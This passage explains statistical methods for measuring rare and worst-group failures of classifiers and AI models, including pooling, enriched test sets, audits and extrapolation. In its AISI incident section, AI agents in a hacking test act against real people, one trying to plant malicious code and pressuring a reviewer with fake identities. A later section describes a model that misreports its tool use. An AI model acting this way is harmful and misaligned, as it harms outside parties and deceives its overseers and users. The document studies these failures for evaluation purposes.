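A tester can also draw a fresh sample from the class that scored worst. The new cases played no part in selecting that class, so its new score is unbiased and an ordinary interval is valid. In the ten-class example, the score would return to 90% on average. A fresh sample corrects the score but not the choice of class. If one class had a true recall of 80% and the other nine had 90%, then with 50 cases each, at least one of the nine would score below the weak class about a quarter of the time. Retesting several of the lowest-scoring classes is therefore safer.

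### Pooling small groups

Results for other groups contain some information about a small one. If a monitor catches about 90% of most kinds of scam, a score of 60% on ten cases of another kind may be bad luck. Empirical Bayes estimators combine the two sources:

pooled estimate = w × the group's own score + (1 − w) × the predicted score

w = A / (A + σ²)

A regression across groups gives the predicted score. σ² is the sampling variance of the group's own score, and A is the variance of the true scores around their predictions. Suppose the prediction is 90% and true scores typically differ from it by five percentage points, so A is 0.0025. If a group scores 60% on ten cases, σ² is 0.024 and the weight on its own score, w = A/(A + σ²), is 0.09, so the pooled estimate is 87%. If it scores 60% on 1,000 cases, w is 0.91 and the estimate is 63%.

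In *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024) tested this on four small language models and various question-answering data sets, most divided by topic or task. They repeatedly drew small samples and compared the estimates with each model's accuracy on the full data. On multiple-choice questions, the pooled estimates' squared error was on average about 30% lower than that of the groups' own scores and 20% lower than the regression's alone.

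Pooling helped less when every group had the same number of questions. It reduced the squared error by 19% with ten questions per group and by 14% with 50. Since the squared error of a group's own score is inversely proportional to its number of cases, pooling at ten questions per group reduced the error about as much as adding two questions to each group would have. On one set of text-generation tasks, where most groups were large, pooling increased the error.

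Herlihy and colleagues instead pool the groups with a structured regression, which fits one model to all the groups' scores. The model has a term for each attribute (such as being over 80) and a term for each complete combination of attributes. A penalty keeps the terms small unless the data support larger ones. The model returns each group's own score if there is no penalty, and the same score for every group if the penalty is very large.

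A test of structured regression used 73,988 hospital admissions of patients with diabetes and a classifier that predicted whether a patient would return within 30 days. The estimates came from 20 test sets of 5,000 admissions each and were compared with the results for all the admissions. Structured regression and empirical Bayes were both much more accurate than scoring each group separately, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. The regression's confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower than the ordinary ones and still contained the true value about as often as they should.

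*Model-based metrics* (Miller, Gatys and colleagues, 2021) describes a form of pooling that models how a classifier's scores are distributed in each group and calculates recall or AUROC from that model. For small groups, Miller and colleagues found this more accurate than scoring each group separately. In the tests by Herlihy and colleagues, however, it was less accurate than the other pooling methods, and its intervals were too narrow. Miller and colleagues recommend checking the model's fit and, if it is poor, calculating the metric from each group's own cases instead.

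Pooling also didn't provide enough cases to compare groups reliably on the measure most relevant here, the share of returning patients that the classifier missed (1 minus recall). Only patients who returned count towards it, so the groups were even smaller. Herlihy and colleagues found no detectable differences between groups, but the intervals were very wide. They attribute the result to the sample size and don't conclude that the classifier worked equally well for everyone.

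Pooling has a more basic drawback for worst-class reporting. It makes estimates more accurate on average by pulling those for unusual groups towards the rest, and a group on which the monitor does very badly is unusual. If the monitor's true recall on the ten-case scam is 60%, the pooled estimate of 87% is 27 points too high. Fogliato and colleagues warn that their intervals have the right coverage only on average over all groups, so coverage may be wrong for a particular group. A pooled estimate can help a tester decide where to collect more cases, but a claim that a specific category is safe should rest on cases from that category.

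### When cases are related

The binomial formulas treat every case as independent. In the 2015 sleep study by Tsinalis and colleagues, the networks recognised 1,654 of 2,762 N1 segments. If the segments were independent, the 95% interval would be 58–62%. The researchers resampled whole recordings instead and got an interval of 55–65%.

It is wider because segments from the same night resemble each other. If a network misreads one person's brain waves, it may misread dozens of segments. With m cases in each recording and a correlation of ρ between cases from the same recording, a standard approximation is

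effective number of cases = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The wider interval corresponds to about 370 independent segments. With about 71 N1 segments per recording, that implies a correlation ρ of about 0.09 between segments from the same recording. At this correlation, 39 recordings would be equivalent to little more than 400 independent segments, however many segments each night contributed. The recordings also came from only 20 people, and two nights from one person are probably alike, so resampling people would probably widen the interval further.

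The same problem arises when tests of AI systems reuse prompts. A developer could get 300,000 trials by sampling 1,000 answers to each of 300 prompts. If each prompt either always causes a failure or never does, the test effectively has 300 cases, and finding no failures rules out only failure rates above 1%, rather than all rates above 1 in 100,000.

### Nineteen actions in ten runs

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI models for the British government, found that AI agents had acted against real people and organisations during a cybersecurity test. AISI had run a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, according to its *Incident Report*. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters. Investigators found 19 unsanctioned actions across ten of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to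 get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the human reviewer, who rejected the code.

The rate per run is 10 in 122, or 8.2%, with an exact 95% interval of 4.0–14.6%. AISI attributes 17 of the actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two, both in a single run, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so nine of the ten runs must have involved Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
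|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10–36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1–15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4–15% |

The overall rate is an average over very different models, and it would have been higher if AISI had run Mythos 5 more often.

Dividing 19 actions by 122 runs gives 16%, but this figure isn't a probability. A single run can contain many actions, so it could exceed 100%. AISI writes that the 19 actions were not separate incidents and came mainly from one sustained effort by one agent. Most of them would not have happened if that agent had never started. The count also depends on how investigators divide up an episode, such as whether they treat creating three fake accounts as one action or three.

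Runs are a better unit, but they weren't fully independent either. One agent left public messages telling other agents on the challenge how to reuse its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. In some runs, an error in the task description also led the agent to believe the challenge had no permitted solution. The interval of 4–15% is therefore probably too narrow even for repeats of the same test. It doesn't extend to other tasks, and AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

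### Bounds on the worst subgroup

When some groups are small, a tester can ask two questions about the worst one: how bad could it be, and how bad has the evidence shown it to be? Himmelreich and colleagues give a bound for each. If m is a group's score and n is its number of cases, then

pessimist's bound = lowest value over all groups of m − 1.64 √(m(1 − m)/n)

optimist's bound = lowest value over all groups of m + 1.64 √(m(1 − m)/n)

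The pessimist assumes the model is inadequate for some group until the data show otherwise, while the optimist assumes it is adequate for every group. The next table applies the formulas to three invented groups.

| Group | Cases | Score | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 92% | 90.6% | 93.4% |
| B | 100 | 85% | 79.1% | 90.9% |
| C | 10 | 80% | 59.3% | 100% |

The pessimist's bound is 59%, from group C, and the optimist's is 91%, from group B. Group C has the lowest score, but its ten cases are too few to lower the optimist's bound. If the tester collected 90 more cases from C and its score stayed at 80%, the pessimist's bound would rise to 73% and the optimist's would fall to 87%. Someone judged by the optimist's bound therefore has a reason to leave small groups small. If the pessimist's bound is used instead, there is a reason to collect more data, or to drop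 group C, which would raise the bound to 79%. The tester should therefore fix the list of groups before the test.

Himmelreich and colleagues looked for the bad incentive by training models on growing shares of standard fairness data sets. Both bounds tended to rise, which they take as a sign that the optimist's bound doesn't discourage data collection in practice. But the models were also improving with more training data, a benefit that a developer doesn't get by only adding test cases for a finished model.

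The pessimist's bound is better suited to severe failures. It can be too high only if the lower limit for the truly worst group is too high, which happens about 5% of the time however many groups there are. It therefore needs no correction for the number of groups, unlike the optimist's bound, which an unlucky result in any one group can make too low. By the same reasoning, a tester who wants to show that none of 50 types of failure occurs more than once in 1,000 uses needs about 3,000 failure-free trials for each type, or 150,000 in total.

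The formulas fail for very small groups. If a model gets five out of five cases right, m(1 − m) is zero and both limits are 100%, but the exact one-sided lower limit is 55%. Using exact limits instead keeps the idea and avoids this error.

### Searching for hidden subsets

All of these methods need a list of groups, but a model may fail on cases that nobody thought to group together. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, search for such cases automatically with a method called OODSelect. They start from a common pattern, called accuracy-on-the-line, in which models that are more accurate in the setting where they were trained are usually also more accurate in a new one. Researchers often take this as evidence that models rarely depend on misleading cues, such as a marking that one hospital puts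 on its X-rays and another doesn't.

MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* describes the OODSelect procedure. Salaudeen trained thousands of models on data from one setting, measured their accuracy there, and applied them to data from a second setting. OODSelect then looks for a subset of the second setting's data on which the models that were most accurate in the first setting are the least accurate. The best models at one hospital were sometimes the worst on up to 75% of the patients at another, even though their average accuracy there was high. Across the settings studied, the share ranged from 6% to 75%.

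These figures show that large subsets can have a reversed order even when the average is good. They don't give the chance that a model will fail in a new hospital, because the method specifically searches for the reversal. The paper's preprint abstract says that accuracy-on-the-line is "often" an artifact of averaging over mixed cases, while the conference abstract says only that it "can be".

A search with enough freedom to choose cases will always find a subset on which a classifier does badly. If a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 cases right, its accuracy on the other 100 is zero. OODSelect has a stricter requirement, that better models do worse on the subset than weaker ones, and the researchers separated out cases that are simply hard to classify. But wrong labels can produce the same pattern. If an X-ray is labeled with the wrong diagnosis, better models will more often give the correct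 one and be marked wrong. When experts disagree about a category as much as they do about N1, this kind of search could collect many doubtful labels.

A subset is more likely to be a real weakness if someone can describe it without mentioning the models' errors. Salaudeen and colleagues report that the cases in each of their subsets have something recognisable in common. For example, chest X-ray models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions, which affect the lining around the lungs. A hospital can check such a description by testing the model on new patients who fit it and whose diagnoses have been confirmed independently. Suppose the model's recall is usually 90% but was 60% in the group the search found. Out of 50 new cases, the model should recognise about 30 if the weakness is real, and about 45 if the search only collected cases the model happened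 to get wrong. A result of 30 would have an exact interval of 45–74%, which excludes 90%.

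## Test sets enriched with severe failures

If a severe failure occurs once in 10,000 uses, a tester who wants 50 examples would have to read about 500,000 random records. A smaller random sample would contain fewer failures, which leaves recall very uncertain. *Automating the Expert Eye* (2026) describes a classifier that looks for a rare pattern in force curves, which record the force as an instrument pulls on a tiny sample. Only 13 of the 970 test curves had the pattern. The classifier found 12 of them, a recall of 92%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 64% to nearly 100%.

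Testers can instead build an enriched test set, in which rare cases are deliberately more frequent than in use. They collect severe failures from incident reports, from simulations or by provoking them, and measure recall on these failures. They measure the false positive rate on ordinary cases, then combine the two rates with the real prevalence of severe failures.

Suppose the test set has 500 severe failures and 500 ordinary cases, and a detector flags 450 of the failures and 5 of the ordinary cases. Recall is 90%, the false positive rate is 1%, and precision on the test set is 450/455, or 98.9%. If 1 case in 10,000 is a failure in real use, the precision formula gives

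0.0001 × 0.9 / (0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.9999 × 0.01) = 0.009

So precision in use is about 0.9%, with 111 false alarms for every failure caught.

Equal numbers of severe failures and ordinary cases are rarely the best split. With 5 false positives among 500 ordinary cases, the 95% interval for the false positive rate is 0.3–2.3%, so precision in use could be from 0.4% to 2.7%. Uncertainty in recall affects this range much less. Ordinary cases are usually easy to obtain, so the tester could use 50,000 of them. If the detector flagged 500 of them, precision would be between about 0.8% and 1.0%.

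Researchers can mistake the effect of a balanced test set for a strength of the model. *Temporal and Behaviour-Aware Multimodal Modelling for Hour-Ahead Hypoglycaemia Prediction During Ramadan Fasting* tested models that predict dangerously low blood sugar, which occurred in about 4% of cases. On a subset balanced 50/50, F1 rose markedly while recall stayed stable. The paper presents this as a sign of robustness, but the higher prevalence would have raised F1 anyway.

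### Importance weights

Testers can do the same conversion by giving each case an importance weight equal to its class's share of cases in use divided by the class's share of the test set. In the example, each failure has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 and each ordinary case a weight of about 2. The 450 correct flags then count as 0.09 and the 5 false alarms as 10, so precision is again 0.9%.

This requires knowing how common failures are. To estimate that, a tester can divide uses into strata, groups that the tester can identify before knowing whether the system fails, such as the topics of requests. If stratum h makes up a share W_h of all uses and the system fails x_h times in n_h trials, then

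estimated failure rate = W₁x₁/n₁ + W₂x₂/n₂ + …

With f_h as the true failure rate in stratum h, the variance of the estimate is the sum of W_h² f_h(1 − f_h)/n_h.

Suppose 1% of requests concern computer security. The tester has 10,000 trials and can either draw them at random or take half from security requests. In both rows of the table, the overall failure rate is about 1 in 10,000.

| Where the system fails | Standard error, random sample | Standard error, half from security |
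|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 security requests, 1 in 1,000,000 others | 1.0 per 10,000 | 0.2 per 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 requests of either kind | 1.0 per 10,000 | 1.4 per 10,000 |

Enrichment helps greatly when the tester guesses correctly where the failures are. A random sample would need about 250,000 trials to match the result in the top row. If failures are spread evenly, enrichment does worse than random sampling because the tester used half of the trials on 1% of the uses. The best number of trials for a stratum is proportional to W_h√(f_h(1 − f_h)), but calculating it requires the failure rates the test is supposed to measure.

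Even a correct guess doesn't necessarily improve the upper bound, though it does improve the estimate. The other requests make up 99% of all uses, and the 5,000 trials on them would probably produce no failures. That result would rule out only failure rates above about 6 per 10,000 for those requests. To show that their failure rate is as low as one in a million, the tester would need about three million trials or some other kind of evidence.

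For drones and vehicles, it may not be obvious how to divide up the possible situations. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, recommends fitting a simple statistical model to earlier test results to predict where failures are likely. The tester draws a share α of new scenarios from the predicted region and the rest from normal operation. If q(x) is the probability of scenario x in the targeted draw and u(x) its probability in normal operation, its weight is

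weight = u(x) / (αq(x) + (1 − α)u(x))

The weight cannot exceed 1/(1 − α), so with α = ½ a failure in an unexpected place counts at most double. Without the draws from normal operation, its weight could be very large. In case studies of adaptive cruise control and a drone, DNV reports more stable estimates and tighter bounds than with random testing. The bounds hold only if the test resembles the real system and the assumed operating conditions are right.

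### Easy positives and easy negatives

Converting to the real prevalence corrects for the proportion of failures in the test set, but it assumes that both the failures and the ordinary cases in the set are about as hard to recognise as those that occur in use. Testers can easily violate this assumption, because the failures they know about are often the ones that somebody noticed or an earlier detector caught.

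In the following invented example, obvious failures make up most of the test set but only half of the real failures. The test set also has no near misses, which are harmless cases that look like failures.

| Kind of case | Share of its class in the test | Share of its class in use | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious failure | 90% | 50% | 99% |
| Subtle failure | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Clearly harmless | 100% | 95% | 0.1% |
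| Near miss | 0% | 5% | 20% |

The test gives a recall of 94% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, but in use they are 75% and 1.1%. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, the tester would predict a precision of 8.6%, but the real value would be 0.7%. Adding more test cases of the same kinds would make the prediction look more certain without correcting it.

Norén, Meldau and Ellenius (2025), in *Critical appraisal of artificial intelligence for rare-event recognition*, warn about unrealistic class balance and a lack of difficult positives. They work in pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for harmful effects. They propose a checklist for people who buy or build systems for recognizing rare events, and they recommend examining individual cases in a structured way as well as calculating scores. They illustrate this with three studies, which cover rules that retrieve reports about pregnancy,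 a system that finds duplicate reports, and a language model that removes people's names.

The name-removal task shows how inaccurate the conversion can be. In *Automated redaction of names in adverse event reports using transformer-based neural networks*, Meldau, Bista and colleagues (2024) tested a model on a standard benchmark of hospital records and on 5,042 randomly chosen reports of suspected side effects from Britain's Yellow Card scheme.

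| | Hospital benchmark | Yellow Card reports |
|---|---|---|
| Share of words that are names | 1.4% | 0.07% |
| Recall | 97% | 87% |
| False positive rate | 0.019% | 0.048% |
| Precision | 98.7% | 55% |

At the Yellow Card prevalence, the benchmark's recall and false positive rate would give a precision of 78%, so the rarity of names explains the fall from 98.7% to 78%. Precision fell further, to 55%, because the model made more errors on the Yellow Card reports, mostly false alarms. Adjusting the benchmark precision for prevalence alone would therefore have overestimated precision on these reports.

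Meldau and colleagues enriched their training data by using other models to pick out Yellow Card reports likely to contain names, but they chose the test reports at random. They caution that such enrichment may leave out names that are hard to recognise. The random test set avoids this problem but has only 71 reports with names.

Random pairs of reports are so rarely duplicates that a random test set would be impractical for duplicate detection. Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance*, looked for pairs of reports that describe the same case in VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database of suspected side effects. They measured recall on duplicates that national authorities had confirmed. To measure precision, they ran each model on random pairs until it had flagged 100, and a doctor checked the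 flagged pairs. The model for drug reports needed 20.5 billion pairs, and 54 of the 100 it flagged were duplicates. Its false positive rate was about two in a billion, so its precision would have been almost 100% on a test set with equal numbers of duplicates and non-duplicates.

Many of the confirmed duplicates were easy to detect because one report cited the other's identification number. Only one of the 100 flagged drug pairs had this clue. Barrett and colleagues therefore measured recall again with the clue hidden, and the new drug model still beat the previous one on every test set. Some of the confirmed duplicates were unfairly hard to detect because the national authorities had details that VigiBase lacks. Recall on drug reports ranged from 40% to 86% across the test sets, so the choice of positives had a large effect.

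The false positive rate can vary just as much between settings. The older method had a precision of 41% on random drug pairs, but when the doctor checked 15 flagged pairs from each of two African countries, none were duplicates. In one of these countries, relying on the method would have reduced the number of reports from 19,042 to 13,363.

The choice of positive cases can change which method looks best. Norén, Caster and colleagues give real examples in which testing detection methods on established side effects led to fundamentally different conclusions from testing them on newly emerging ones. In an interview for Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *How to use artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance, part 2*, Norén recommends a pilot study in the setting where people will use the system, because an enriched test set is "no longer like reality".

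### Counting failures with an imperfect detector

The formula (flagged share − F) / (R − F) corrects a flagged share for the detector's mistakes, where R is the detector's recall and F is its false positive rate. When failures are rare, a small error in the estimate of F can change the result a lot. For example, if the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, R is 90% and F is exactly 1%, the detector flags 1.0089% of records. The table shows the corrected failure rate for different estimates of F.

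| Estimate of F | Corrected failures per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.90% | 12.2 |
| 0.99% | 2.1 |
| 1.00% | 1.0 |
| 1.01% | −0.1 |
| 1.10% | −10.2 |

An error in F of a hundredth of a percentage point is as large as the failure rate. To estimate the failure rate to within about 10%, a tester would need to measure F on more than 100 million ordinary cases, and people would have to make sure that these cases contain no failures. If the tester takes records from normal use and assumes they are all harmless, the estimate of F will on average equal the flagged share, so the corrected failure rate will be zero.

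If people check the flags, the tester no longer needs F:

failure rate = flagged share × precision / R

Barrett and colleagues found 54 true duplicates in 20.5 billion pairs, or 2.6 per billion. Dividing by recall gives an estimated 3 duplicates per billion pairs if recall is 86%, and nearly 7 if it is 40%. This range is much better than an estimate that could be negative, but it depends on whether the collected duplicates resemble the rest.

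### Auditing the unflagged cases

A two-stage audit also removes the need for R. People check the flagged cases and a random sample of the unflagged ones, then use the failure rate in that sample to estimate the number of failures among all unflagged cases.

Suppose a million records contain 100 failures. The same detector flags 10,089 records, and reviewers find 90 failures among them. The other 10 failures are among the 989,911 unflagged records. If reviewers read 10,000 of these at random, they have about a 90% chance of finding no failures. In that case, they would estimate that there are 90 failures in total and that the detector's recall is 100%.

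But if they find one, it counts as 99, because they read only 1 in 99 unflagged records. The estimated total rises from 90 to 189, and estimated recall falls to 48%. The same detector and records can produce either result. The estimated total is right on average, but any single audit will probably put it either slightly too low or far too high. Reporting a bound is therefore better. With no misses in the sample, there could still be about 300 among the unflagged records, so recall could be as low as 23%.

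A reviewer's mistake has the same large weight as a real miss. If reviewers wrongly call 1 in 10,000 harmless records a failure, they will record one miss in the sample on average, even if the detector missed nothing. A second person should check every apparent miss without knowing the first person's decision.

Reading more of the unflagged records with high detector scores can make the estimate steadier. If reviewers read the 10,000 highest-scoring records, each miss there counts only once in the estimate. They still need a random sample of the rest, because a detector may give very low scores to a kind of failure it was not trained on.

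*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) describes a much larger audit of a keyword search for pregnancy in about five million police crash reports. The search found 5,416 reports. A model then screened 499,306 reports drawn at random from the rest and found 45 about pregnancies that the search had missed. Each sampled report represents about ten, so the search missed roughly 450, with a 95% interval of about 330 to 600. One more or one fewer miss in the sample would change this estimate by only about ten reports.

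In *Counting the Uncounted*, human coders judged about 78% of the search's matches to be correct, after weighting, so the search found about 4,200 real cases and had a recall of around 90%. The total doesn't include pregnancies that both the keywords and the screening model missed. The audit could cover half a million reports only because the model screened them. Coders checked only 407 reports themselves, although they agreed closely on the ones that two people read.

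### Total expected harm or a limit for each class

A failure count gives a leaked initial the same weight as a leaked full name. In the Yellow Card test, Meldau and colleagues found that the model left at least part of a name in 13 reports. An expert who graded these by harm judged that one identified a person directly, two could do so in combination with other details, and ten probably couldn't identify anyone. Adding handwritten rules caught one of the missed surnames but more than tripled the false alarms, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful the leak would be.

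One way to include severity is to add up the expected harm:

expected harm per use = p₁f₁c₁ + p₂f₂c₂ + …

Here p_k is the share of uses in class k, f_k is the system's failure rate in that class, and c_k is the cost of one failure. The table applies this to an invented AI assistant.

| Class of request | Share of uses | Failure rate | Failures per million uses | Cost of one failure | Expected harm per million uses |
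|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 20% | 1% | 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 |
| Medical advice | 2% | 0.1% | 20 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Attacking a power grid | 0.001% | 1% | 0.1 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

The total is 13,000, mostly from medical advice. Suppose an update halves the medical failures but makes the assistant four times as likely to help with an attack on a power grid. The total falls to 11,000, so the update looks like an improvement. But if we weight helping with an attack at 1,000,000 instead of 10,000, the update raises the total from 112,000 to 407,000. Nobody can measure the right weight precisely, and reasonable people could easily disagree by a factor of 100.

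A developer can instead set a separate limit for each severe class, such as 0.2 failures per million uses for attacks on power grids. The update, at 0.4 failures per million, would exceed this limit however much it improved the medical advice. Enriched testing makes such a limit practical to check. Only 10 in a million requests concern attacks on power grids, so the limit allows a failure rate of 2% on those requests. About 150 trials without a failure would be enough to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 2%, compared with about 15 million random uses. The calculation relies on knowing how common these requests are and on testing realistic ones.

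Limits also have drawbacks. They don't reward further reductions in failures once the system meets them, and they don't help a developer decide how many harmless requests the assistant should refuse in order to meet them. Choosing a limit of 0.2 instead of 2 also involves an implicit judgment about how bad the failures are. For severe failures, a sensible compromise is to set limits first and then minimise expected harm among the systems that meet them. This at least prevents better formatting from compensating for help with an attack.

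*An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) argues that the harm from missing an event often grows as the event becomes rarer, roughly in proportion to 1/prevalence. A class would then keep the same weight in the total harm however rare it became. This is plausible for a loan default in a portfolio that everyone considered safe, because the surprise can alarm regulators. It is hard to justify as a general rule, because an attack on a power grid doesn't do ten times as much damage when such attacks become ten times rarer.

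### Coverage and scoring of AI safety benchmarks

Many AI safety benchmarks are enriched test sets because they consist largely of requests that could lead to harm. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that few measure severity or show how their scores relate to actual use.

| Finding | Benchmarks out of 210 |
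|---|---|
| Test only known risks in predefined ways | 170 |
| Search for new forms of known risks | 33 |
| Look for entirely unforeseen behaviour | 2 |
| Rely mainly or only on pass-or-fail rates | 166 |
| Distinguish levels of severity | 36 |
| Give a principled reason for those levels | 14 |
| Test single exchanges in isolation | 143 |

Many of these benchmarks have another form of the easy-positives problem. A system may refuse every harmful request in a fixed list but fail when someone spreads one of those requests over several messages. Severity grades are also hard to use in an expected-harm calculation, because it is often unclear whether a level 4 failure is twice as bad as a level 2 failure or a thousand times as bad.

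Yu and colleagues recommend combining benchmark failure rates with estimates of how common each risk is in real use. They calculate that systems with similar benchmark scores can differ about tenfold in the resulting estimate of risk. For example, suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of two kinds of request, which make up 1% and 0.01% of real use. A system that fails on 9% of the more common kind and 1% of the rarer kind has the same average score as a system with the opposite rates, but it fails about eight times as often in use. It could still be the safer system if failures on the rarer kind are much more severe.

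They also suggest treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in use and adding a safety margin, as engineers do. This makes sense if real requests of the same kind are more varied or more persistent than those in the test. But the failure rate on a set of mostly harmful requests can be far higher than the rate over all uses, most of which are harmless. Without knowing how common each kind of request is, a tester can't tell whether the benchmark's rate overstates or understates the risk in use.

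## Estimating failure rates too low to sample directly

Enriched tests work when a tester knows which requests to add, but a language model may also fail on a request that looks ordinary, or give one bad answer to a request it almost always handles well. At large volumes, even very rare failures happen often. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a failure that occurs once in a million messages would occur about 2,500 times a day.

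Measuring such a rate by plain sampling is expensive. If the true rate is p and a tester runs n independent trials, the standard error of the estimate, as a share of p, is

relative error = √((1 − p) / (np)) ≈ 1 / √(expected number of failures)

Estimating a failure rate with a relative error of 10% takes about 100 failures. If the rate is one in a million, that means running and checking about 100 million trials. By the 3/n rule, three million trials without a failure would rule out rates above one in a million, but wouldn't give an estimate of the rate itself.

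### Which prompt arrives and which response the model draws

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and they normally pick each token at random, using probabilities computed from the text so far. The same prompt can therefore produce a safe response 999,999 times and a failure once. If r(x) is the probability that a response to prompt x is a failure, then

overall failure rate = average of r(x) over the prompts that arrive

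Suppose two models both fail once in a million uses. For model A, r(x) is one in a million on every prompt. Model B always fails on one prompt in a million and never on the others. A tester who draws many responses to a single prompt will eventually see model A fail, but will almost certainly not see model B fail. To find model B's failures, the tester needs many different prompts, with only one response to each.

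Most methods for rare failures deal with only one of these sources of randomness. Importance sampling and splitting usually estimate r(x) for one fixed prompt, although some versions vary the prompt and remove the randomness from the response. Extrapolation and replaying real conversations cover both.

### Replaying real conversations

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) sampled prompts and responses much as they occur in use. They took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying information, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next response. Other language models graded the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as disallowed sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. The share of responses showing each kind is the forecast of its rate in the new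 model. OpenAI has started using the method in its safety reviews before release, according to its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts before they looked at the real rates. Most forecasts for three of the models were within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least 1.5 times between models, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 92% of the cases where it could be compared with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. The difficult prompts gave the right direction in 54% of those cases. But for GPT-5.4 the simulation did no better than a forecast that every rate would stay the same, partly because many of the rates hardly changed.

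The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They estimate that with identical environments, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

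This method is still plain sampling, so it measures very rare failures poorly. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations has about a 10% chance of including it at least once. Grader errors are another limit, because even a very low false positive rate can produce more false alarms than there are real failures.

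### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A test without failures can still show how close the model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call r(x) the elicitation probability of a query. A query that the model refuses in every test may have an elicitation probability of one in a million, and another may have one in a thousand. They found that the largest of these probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of queries increases, and used this to forecast the risk in a larger deployment:

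1. Estimate the elicitation probability r of each test query, either from the model's token probabilities or by drawing many responses.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log r), which rises with r.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries with a higher score.
4. For a deployment of n queries, set S to 1/n. The solution, ψ = −(log n + b)/a, is the score that about one query in n exceeds. Convert it back to a probability.

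The straight line means each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log r for the riskiest query by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10⁻⁵. Then −log₁₀ r falls from 6 to 5, a factor of 5/6. Multiplying by 5/6 twice more gives 3.5 for 100,000 queries, a probability of about 3 in 10,000. Multiplying once more gives 2.9 for a million queries, or about 1.3 in 1,000.

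Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance and ran them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 queries and compared most of the forecasts with the results on 10,000 to 90,000 others. As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to all of the scores, which assumes that −log r is log-normally distributed. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 is a factor of ten.

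| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.3–4.0 |
| Chance of at least one failure (from 1,000 test queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The log-normal fit depends mostly on ordinary queries, and a small misfit there can become a large error in the tail. It also underestimated the highest probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

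An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is still a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of these forecasts were within one order of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. With only ten scores, one unusual query can change the slope of the line.

The third row combines both sources of chance. If query i has elicitation probability rᵢ, then

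chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…(1 − rₙ)

The probability that at least one query elicits a failure can be high even if each query is very unlikely to elicit one. With a million queries that each have a one-in-a-million chance of eliciting a failure, it is 63%.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 full responses to each query and counted those that contained a key term. The average error for the highest probability was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. These probabilities were probably larger than those of single sentences, which leaves less room for large errors on this scale.

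### When the tests lack a rare kind of input

Extrapolation needs the highest scores to stay on the line far beyond the test. It also needs the test to include the kinds of input that cause the worst failures in use. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, examine what happens when these assumptions fail. (An earlier version had the title *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*.)

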